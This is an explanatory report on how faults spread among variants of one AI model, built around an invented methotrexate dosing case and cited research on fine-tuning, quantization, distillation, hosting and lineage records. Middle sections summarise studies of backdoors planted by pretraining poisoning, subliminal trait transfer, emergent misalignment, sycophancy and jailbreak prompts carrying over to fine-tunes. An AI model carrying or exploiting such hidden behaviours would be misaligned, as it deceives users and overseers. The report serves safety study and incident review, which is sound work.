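# Incident Reporting Across Variants and Derivatives of the Same AI Model

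## What are model variants, and why does one failure raise questions about the others?

Incident reporting means telling a company, a regulator or a public database about an event in which a product caused or contributed to harm. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long relied on it, and governments are now extending it to artificial intelligence. Reporting is harder for AI models because one model usually exists in many forms. A developer trains a base model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Other people then retrain it, compress it, blend it with other models, rent it out from their own servers or add their own instructions. A variant is any version that differs in its weights, numerical precision, instructions, safeguards or hosting. A derivative is a variant that someone made by changing an existing model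 or by training on its outputs. When one variant fails, other variants of the same model may have the same fault.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. A contractor fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old clinic letters, then quantizes it (stores its weights at lower precision) so that it fits on the hospital's only suitable server. A doctor asks the model for a methotrexate schedule for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with that disease take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The model recommends 15 mg a day. The patient takes this dose for six days and ends up in intensive care, which makes the event an incident. If a pharmacist had caught the prescription, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

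Real hospitals have built similar systems. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed public announcements by China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments of the open-weight model DeepSeek in 48 of them by June 2025. (A deployment is a model as served, with its hardware, software, instructions, tools and filters.) The stated uses of 23 deployments included recommending treatment or medication. At least 37 deployments were private installations, and 32 of the announcements did not include the model version. The announcements do not prove that doctors used the systems much. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* identifies keeping patient data on site and the low cost of fine-tuning as reasons for the model's appeal.

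Suppose the contractor in the invented case sold the same fine-tuned model to eleven other clinics. The hospital would then ask who else might get "daily" when the answer should be "weekly".

| Who else might have the fault | Why | Who knows that they exist |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | The error may come from its original training data | The upstream developer, the organisation that made it |
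| The eleven other clinics | They run the contractor's fine-tune | The contractor |
| Fine-tunes by strangers | They started from the same base model | Each maker, and the public if the maker published the model and named its parent |
| Companies that rent out the base model | They serve the same weights | Those companies and their customers |
| Copies in other countries | Any of the above | Whoever runs them; a foreign regulator only if somebody tells it |

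No one has the whole list. If the hospital had used a closed model through the developer's interface, the developer could at least have looked up which accounts were using it. Because the weights were downloaded instead, the developer may not know that the hospital uses the model.

Which rows of the table matter depends on where the error came from. A shared fault is an error that two or more related models get from a common source, such as muddled dosing text in the base model's training data. A variant-specific fault comes from the step that made one variant, so related models do not have it. Telling the two apart starts with knowing what each step does to a model.

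### How people make variants

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The network's structure and most of what the parent learned stay the same, but any weight can change, and the effects may reach well beyond the subject of the new data. Developers encounter this when they retrain their own models. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

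An adapter does a similar job but requires training far fewer weights. Its maker freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on file. In the common method, LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices and the only parts trained. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, at a width of 8, hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The parent's weights stay the same, including any faults in them, and the add-on may or may not correct those faults. An adapter is also specific to the base version it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, warn that it behaves unpredictably when loaded onto any other version.

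Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which changes nearly every weight a little but keeps the network's layout. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantization software typically divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale and rounds every weight to a step on that scale. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4.

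Rounding harms some models more than others. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five small models, three of them adapted for medicine, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on the multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits, of two medical models, BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score on one exam and Meditron-7B lost nothing. The BioMistral result is less reliable than it looks, because its score fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, and both are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. More worryingly, Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all its exam accuracy at 4 bits, but its rate of refusing harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%. A hospital that tested only the compressed model's accuracy would have missed this change.

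*When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) has an example close to the methotrexate case. A compressed medical model chose the same answer as the original to a question about heart failure, but its explanation wrongly called enalapril a diuretic. "The 4-bit version" of a model can also mean more than one file. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) compared six 4-bit conversions of the same weights, from five codebases, and found that no two were bit-for-bit identical. Differences that small may never matter to a patient, but strictly speaking, testing one conversion does not test the others.

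In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student", usually a smaller model, to imitate them. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, but it learns from the teacher's answers, mistakes included. A teacher that wrote "daily" for methotrexate could pass on that error if the collected answers included one about the drug's dosing. Cesarano and Monperrus also count the set of training examples as a parent, since a gap or mistake there ends up in the student too.

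A merge combines the weights of two or more models and needs no further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of two models' weights, number by number: αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. The merged model can inherit faults from any of the originals. Merging takes little skill. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people do it on home computers, sometimes without a graphics processor, and merges make up roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard.

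A company can also make a variant without changing the weights. It can change the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, or the filters that block and rewrite the model's inputs and outputs. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A copy of the same weights without that instruction would not have been prompted to do so. In the hospital example, an instruction to answer in five words or fewer might have been enough to make the model leave out "weekly".

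The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, tested 19 services that offer the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and found quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6 on a 100-point composite. Six of the 19 ran the model at 8 bits instead of 16. Some outside hosts may serve lower-precision versions without telling customers, as *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's site for comparing models, acknowledges. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, therefore treat each hosted service as a distinct object and separate claims about an exact set of weights, a named version and a whole family of models.

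A model's lineage is the record of which models it came from and how. Hugging Face, a public model library, lets publishers record part of this lineage. *Model Cards*, its instructions for publishers, lists four relations to a parent model: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. It has no label for a distilled student, a changed prompt or a different host.

The hospital's copy was fine-tuned and quantized, then given a system prompt. Any of those steps may have changed "weekly" to "daily", or the error may already have been in the base model.

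### What an incident report is for

A report can raise an alarm, help others learn, or hold somebody to account. An alarm has to be quick and can be short. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) suggest that after a severe event, a company might file a brief first notice so officials can judge whether to step in, then add its findings later. Reports meant for learning need much more detail about causes. Reports of near misses also help people learn, and near misses are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study which found that 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

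Holding people accountable for incidents conflicts with learning from them, because people who expect a fine tend to keep quiet. Wei and Heim studied nine American safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems serving both goals are rare. American aviation dealt with the conflict by having NASA, which has no power over airlines, run its best-known voluntary reporting scheme. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the questions that the AI field has yet to answer.

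An incident report may come from a developer or hospital with a legal duty to report, or from an employee, a patient, a researcher or a journalist. It may go to a regulator, an agency without enforcement powers, a public database or the supplier. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI incidents followed that pattern, the doctor would tell the hospital, the hospital would tell the contractor, and the developer of the base model might never hear about the problem.

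A report's purpose also affects what it should say about other models. A report meant as an alarm is more useful if it names models that may be related early, even on weak evidence. In a report meant for learning, the exact version and every step in how it was made matter more than speed. If the report will be used to assign blame, the contractor and the base model's developer each have a reason to blame the other.

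### Reporting, naming and reviewing

After the methotrexate case, someone has to decide whether to report the event, whether to name related models in the report, and whether to check those models. These decisions depend on different facts, though they are easy to confuse.

Whether to report an incident depends on what happened to the patient and on the law, since each law defines "incident" in its own, narrower way. The hospital can decide without knowing what else people have built on the same base model.

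Naming a variant depends on its lineage. A line such as "a 4-bit copy of this model, this version, fine-tuned by this contractor" accuses nobody and gives the recipient a place to start looking. Standard forms do little to prompt reporters for this information. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed report template has fields for the name and version of each system whose behaviour may have contributed to the event, but that section has no field for the parent model and no place for a sibling that played no part in the event.

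After one model fails, a related-model review tests whether its relatives have the same fault. The review takes access, time and money. In the invented case, a tester could put the methotrexate question, many times and in several wordings, to four copies: the base model and the fine-tune, each at full precision and at 4 bits. If the base model fails at full precision, everything built on it may have the same fault. If the base model passes at both precisions and the fine-tune fails at both, the likely cause is the contractor's data, and the eleven other clinics need to be told. If only the compressed fine-tune fails, that points to a fault in that file or in how fine-tuning and compression combined, and other clinics running the same file would still need to know. If all four pass, the cause is more likely to be the system prompt or the rest of the hospital's setup. The contractor can run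 this test, but the hospital probably cannot, because it never received the uncompressed fine-tune.

Any of the three can happen without the others. A developer may review a whole model family after a near miss that no one was legally required to report, and a regulator may receive a report that names a base model but do no testing.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A rule for reviewing related models after one fails can miss a shared fault or flood reviewers with reports on models that don't have it. In the first case, the hospital switches off its copy and the file is closed, while the eleven other clinics go on getting the same answer. The second could happen if every host of a base model had to file whenever one copy failed. Li and colleagues found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025, so a single event in one hospital could have produced 23 further reports, not counting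 private copies. Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use swamp the system. Reviewing sound models would also leave less time for the faulty one. While little is known about which model came from which, a looser rule would miss fewer shared faults but produce more unnecessary reports, whereas better lineage records would reduce both errors.

How to count these failures is also unsettled. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues asked whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread over many separate deployments, but they left both questions open. Suppose each of the contractor's twelve customers had one patient who took methotrexate daily for a day or two and recovered. Counting by deployment gives twelve minor events, perhaps none serious enough for anyone to report. Counting by the contractor's fine-tune gives one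 event with twelve victims. Counting by base model also gives one event, but it includes every similar dosing error from fine-tunes the contractor has never heard of, whether or not the errors have the same cause.

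## Do failures pass from a model to its relatives?

Failures often pass from a model to its relatives, but seldom in exactly the same form. In experiments, models made from the same base tend to share broad weaknesses, while the particular questions they get wrong depend more on how each was trained afterwards. Fine-tuning, compression and hosting also add new faults. Models with no known common ancestor make many of the same mistakes too, so a shared error does not prove a shared source.

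### What derivatives inherit from the base model

Swapping the fine-tuning data between two base models can help show whether a weakness comes from the base or from fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One of these is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from the base.

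The grouping was loose, however. Itzhak and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group and approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. Grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Public fine-tunes of two other bases, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. The base mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but knowing the base would not have been enough to predict how a given derivative would behave.

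Security weaknesses can also pass from a base model to its fine-tunes. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts that defeated a base model's safeguards worked better on that model's fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

Hidden behaviours are harder to study because they stay dormant until the input contains a particular cue. Researchers plant them on purpose and check whether ordinary training removes them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted one in 0.1% of a model's original training data and followed it with three stages of clean training. Each test gave the model 32 tries and counted the behaviour as present if it appeared at least once. Two of the settings used models with 4 billion weights. In one, the behaviour was present in 92.0% of tests after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the third. In the other,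 the figures were 13.1% and 10.5%.

Before the first clean stage, the behaviour seldom appeared, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which people would use it. This complicates the test of four copies in the hospital example. A raw base model may pass only because it has not learned to hold a conversation and so cannot yet show the fault. A tester who saw it pass and the fine-tune fail could wrongly suspect the contractor's data. It is safer to compare the fine-tune with a chat version of the same model, if the developer has published one.

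Later fine-tuning sometimes removes a planted behaviour by accident. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in the open model Qwen3-8B, then trained it on a second behaviour that they controlled. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased the first behaviour about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first behaviour survived in full or in part, or its cue began to set off the second behaviour. When they planted two to four behaviours together, the second round erased each one only about 36% of the time. Training away the second behaviour afterwards removed most of the planted behaviours that had survived. These results come from one model, so the percentages may not apply to others.

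Ordinary harmful tendencies may also outlast later training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which harmless retraining lowered a model's misbehaviour score on one prompt from 95 to 55. A single prompt is very thin evidence, but it illustrates how a fault can become milder without going away.

Evidence from public model libraries is less direct. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable on Hugging Face. Of these, 3,765 have a named parent model, and in 57 cases (1.5%) the parent is also flagged. This could mean that few vulnerabilities pass down, that scans miss many vulnerable parents, or that the child's problem is unrelated to the parent's. People had also built 419 further models on 136 of the flagged models. One of the 136 was medalpaca-7b, a medical model with 32 fine-tuned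 variants. The paper's counts of flags and parent links don't establish how many of the 419 have the same fault as the model they were built on.

### The same weakness on different questions

Two models can have the same weakness and still fail on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied how readily models give up an answer when a user disagrees, using 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, from early training to release. Each model read a short moral story followed by a verdict the researchers had written on its behalf. A user then pushed back or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

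In one story, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. With pushback, the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, which is built on the same Llama-3.1 8B base, it rose from 49% to 60%.

Huang and Cai then tried to predict on which questions a released model would give way under pressure. They first allowed for how each model answered without pressure, since some verdicts flip easily anyway. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own previous training stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling, a model trained from the same base by another route, removed 19%. For the larger Tülu-3 70B, they also used each source to pick the fifth of questions on which the model was most sensitive to pressure. Picks based on its earlier stage were right 90% of the time and picks based on a sibling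 50%, compared with 20% for random picks.

This is compatible with the findings of Itzhak and colleagues, who mostly compared average tendencies. When they compared individual scenarios, the base still mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but by a smaller margin, with a silhouette score of 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data. A derivative may resemble its base more if it has been retrained less. Huang and Cai found that the base was a much better guide to five models that had skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning and gone straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. For those five, using the base as a guide removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

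In the hospital example, asking a sibling model the doctor's exact question would be a weak test, because the sibling might correctly answer "weekly" for methotrexate and wrongly answer "daily" for another weekly drug. A better test would include other weekly drugs, other wordings, and a user who insists on the wrong answer.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation can pass on both the mistakes in a teacher's answers and traits that nobody can see in those answers. Cloud and colleagues reported the transfer of hidden traits in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student becomes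 more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the original effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated subject, tends to move the student's weights in the same direction the teacher's had moved. This reasoning does not apply to models with different starting weights. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction, for three animals.

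A shared base model now looks helpful but not necessary for passing on a trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student shared, using small research models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how many students favoured their teacher's preferred animal more strongly than did any comparison student, taught by a model without that preference.

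| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Same family, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually small when students learned only from the teacher's words. Other students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information. With this method, transfer was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers increasingly train models this way, so a reviewer cannot rule out that a student inherited a failure just because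 it has a different base model.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million of them. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under its default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Someone checking a distilled model for a hidden trait should therefore use the system prompt it is deployed with.

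In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to express traits similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a search for the teacher's exact fault could miss a similar one in the student. Most of this work, though, concerns preferences for animals, trees and colours, which makes it weak evidence about whether a dosing error could pass through unrelated data.

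### Faults that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can make it misbehave on many others. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three fine-tuned models that researchers use as deliberately bad examples, one each trained on medical, financial and sports material. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

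Researchers dispute how often this happens by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the problem concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion weights. The models learned their intended task before they began to misbehave. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Two contractors could therefore train the same base model on the same letters and get different faults because one trained for longer.

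Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual rates of misbehaviour depend on a small set of questions, on which model judges the answers and on the threshold for counting an answer as misbehaviour. The study tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. A review that compared sibling models only on an overall score could easily conclude that they shared a fault when they did not.

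Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples weakened it severely. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) lists similar findings for several model families and for models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how answers begin can undo much of it. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier researchers found that harmless examples weakened safety training when the model's internal representations of them were similar to those of harmful examples.

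Fine-tuning on the contractor's clinic letters might therefore have weakened the model's refusals even if every letter was accurate. All twelve customers run the same file, so they would all have that fault. A second contractor who fine-tuned the same base on different letters might also weaken its refusals, without ever using the first contractor's model. The two faults would look inherited, but each contractor would have introduced one independently.

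Even a light fine-tune can change how a model behaves on subjects it wasn't tuned on. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, a statistical test could tell its continuations from the original model's more than half the time. The test detected a change in wording, and nobody checked whether the change was harmful.

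Some faults depend on both the base model and the fine-tuning, so a fault cannot always be attributed to just one of them. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B and Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model built on it, recognise suspicious computer commands. Both use much the same internal mechanism, but fine-tuning concentrated it in fewer parts and tied it more closely to particular terms, which made the fine-tuned model easier to evade. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal state before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would misbehave on afterwards.

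Little of this work samples the fine-tunes people actually use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small base models, chose a few per base, favouring the best documented, and acknowledges that this biases the sample. A model like the contractor's, sold privately with no public documentation, would not have been included.

### Faults that appear at lower precision

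In Twagirayezu and Mitra's tests, compression to 8 bits barely lowered exam scores, while compression to 4 bits sometimes lowered scores or weakened refusals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared outputs instead, using five models, prompts in five languages and about ten answers to each prompt. Their test readily detected the change from full precision to 8 or 4 bits, but was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies. So an 8-bit copy can score about the same on an exam while wording its answers differently enough for such a test to detect.

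If a related-model review finds the methotrexate error in the full-precision model, the compressed copies probably have it too, because rounding isn't meant to correct errors. If the error first appears at 4 bits, the full-precision parent probably doesn't have it, but other 4-bit copies need their own test.

### Faults that belong to the host

A model can also fail because of the machines and software that run it, even when nothing is wrong with its weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or inconsistent, which at first looked like normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the complaints to three separate infrastructure bugs. The bugs degraded answers only intermittently, and Anthropic ran the service on three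 hardware platforms, so one customer could get a poor answer while another got a normal one from the same model.

On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second issue had also affected Claude Opus 3. It marked the incident as resolved five days later. A serving fault can affect any model that runs on the faulty system, while the same weights work normally on another system, so lineage would be a poor guide to which other models are affected.

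Openly released weights make this easier to study, because anyone can run a reference copy and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test sends the same prompts to a host and to the reference copy, several times each. It then measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If S(R,R) is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, S(H,H) between two from the host, and S(R,H) between one of each, the test computes

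D = S(R,R) + S(H,H) − 2S(R,H).

If the host is running the same model in the same way, answers from the two sources should match each other about as well as answers from the same source do, and D should be close to zero. A large D means the host is serving something measurably different.

In summer 2024, the researchers checked 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including every Perplexity service they tested. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, though the researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

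Outputs can differ without being worse. On programming problems, larger gaps correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The test also cannot identify the cause of a difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports the same limit in its own method, since a swapped model can look from the outside like a hidden prompt, an added search tool or some other change in how the host runs the service.

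Later checks also found differences between hosts, though not always at the same ones. *DiFR* (2025) compared four hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Groq was close to the reference, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, possibly for harmless reasons such as a different chat format. A year earlier, Gao, Liang and Guestrin had found nearly the reverse for the same model, with Groq failing one of their three tests and DeepInfra passing them all. The methods differ, so the hosts may not have changed, but passing an earlier test clearly doesn't guarantee that a host will pass a later one.

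Closed models can vary in the same way when they are sold through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to three unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. The versions that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from the official ones on both a mathematics test and a science test. If a reseller's version gave a dangerous answer, the developer might search its own model for a fault it doesn't have.

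The hospital in the invented case hosts the model itself. If its serving software had cut off the end of the answer, including the word "weekly", the contractor's other customers would have the same problem only if they ran the same software with the same settings.

### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

The faults discussed so far were shared by models with the same weights, training data, teacher or server. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 open models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for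 random guessing.

Relatedness between the models explained part of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing an architecture (the layout of the network) added 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5 points, more than twice the 2.2 for coming from the same company. More accurate models get fewer questions wrong, but they tend to get them wrong in the same way.

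Some pairs of models made very similar errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a vision model based on the same generation of text model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. The two may have an undisclosed connection, but proving it would take methods other than comparing errors.

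Shared errors can shut people out even when organisations choose different models. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers picking applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. When the models picked, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

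Comparing errors fairly takes some care, because two good models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. By that measure, leading models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

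They also found that when models marked other models' answers, all nine judges tested favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own. Qwen2.5-72B rated its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A related-model review that used a relative of the failed model as its judge could therefore miss the error it was meant to find.

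Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions and on models from early 2025 or before, so they are weaker evidence about free-text medical advice from current models. They still mean that if an unrelated model also answered "daily" for methotrexate, the most likely explanation might be muddled text on the public internet. A review of only one model family would then be too narrow.

### Where each kind of fault sits

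The table lists the relatives most likely to share each kind of fault. A review can start with these relatives, but tests on the actual models can show that any entry is wrong.

| Kind of fault | Where it sits | Who probably shares it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| General weakness of the base model | Base model's weights | Most fine-tunes and compressed copies, though often on different questions | Fairly good for average tendencies, weaker for single errors |
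| Hidden behaviour planted in the base | Base model's weights, sometimes with no sign until chat training | Fine-tunes, unless later training happened to erase it | Thin: deliberate experiments on a few small models |
| Trait learned from a teacher model | Student's weights | Other students of the same teacher, especially those that share its base | Mixed: studies disagree, and most traits were harmless tastes |
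| Fault from fine-tuning | Fine-tuned weights or adapter | Every copy of that fine-tune; other fine-tunes may develop a similar fault independently | Good that it happens, disputed how often |
| Fault from base and fine-tuning together | Fine-tuned weights, building on a mechanism in the base | Copies of that fine-tune, and perhaps siblings with similar training | Thin: a few detailed cases |
| Fault from compression | The compressed file | Everyone who runs that file, and possibly other copies at the same precision | Varies by model, clearest at 4 bits |
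| Fault in the system prompt or filters | The deployment's settings | Any deployment with the same settings | Mostly single incidents, such as Grok's in May 2025 |
| Fault in hosting | The host's hardware or software | Any model on the same system, related or not | Good that hosts differ, poor on why |
| Mistake common to many models | Possibly training text that developers have in common | Unrelated models too, especially accurate ones | Good for multiple-choice tests, thin for free-text advice |

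## How can anyone tell that two models are related?

Investigators have to find a failed model's relatives before they can check them. The simplest evidence is the publisher's statement of which model it started from, but most models on Hugging Face don't include one. Investigators can instead compare two models' weights, which works very well if they have both files. If they can only query a model, they can compare its answers with those of possible parents, which is less reliable. These methods can show that two models are related, but not that they have the same fault.

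### What publishers declare

On Hugging Face, a publisher names a model's parent in a field called base_model, at the top of the model's card. The field holds one name, or several if the model is a merge. Hugging Face infers the type of change, such as quantization, unless the publisher states it. Users can list all the models whose publishers named the same parent.

Linking each child to its parent produces a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds such trees from the records of 1.86 million models. In one of them, IBM's Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, but the tree runs to five generations. Some models in the data are nearly 40 generations from their earliest recorded ancestor.

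The trees contain only what publishers chose to enter. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Some of the rest are originals with no parent to name, so not all of them are missing a record. Laufer and colleagues also note that two sizes of the same model, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, usually appear as separate base models with no link between them.

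Models further down the family tree tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A fine-tune of a fine-tune, which a hospital might well buy, is therefore likely to be less well documented than the famous model it descends from.

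Some of the parents that publishers name are useless or wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filters out entries that name the model as its own parent, give only a generic name, or point to a folder on someone's computer. *Spanner* (2026), which compares models by their weights, checked 101 declared parents and disagreed with two. It also describes eight training runs listed under Qwen3-1.7B whose weights were much closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version without chat training, so a reviewer who trusted that label would test the wrong version.

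*Spanner* does not call any of these labels false. A wrong label does not imply dishonesty either, since *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) mentions omitted entries, simple mistakes and copies re-uploaded by third parties. Two disagreements in 101 is a low rate, but it covers only models whose publishers had named a parent.

### Comparing weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts from random numbers, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model starts from the parent's weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this difference to test whether two models had separate random starts. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that they did:

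H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

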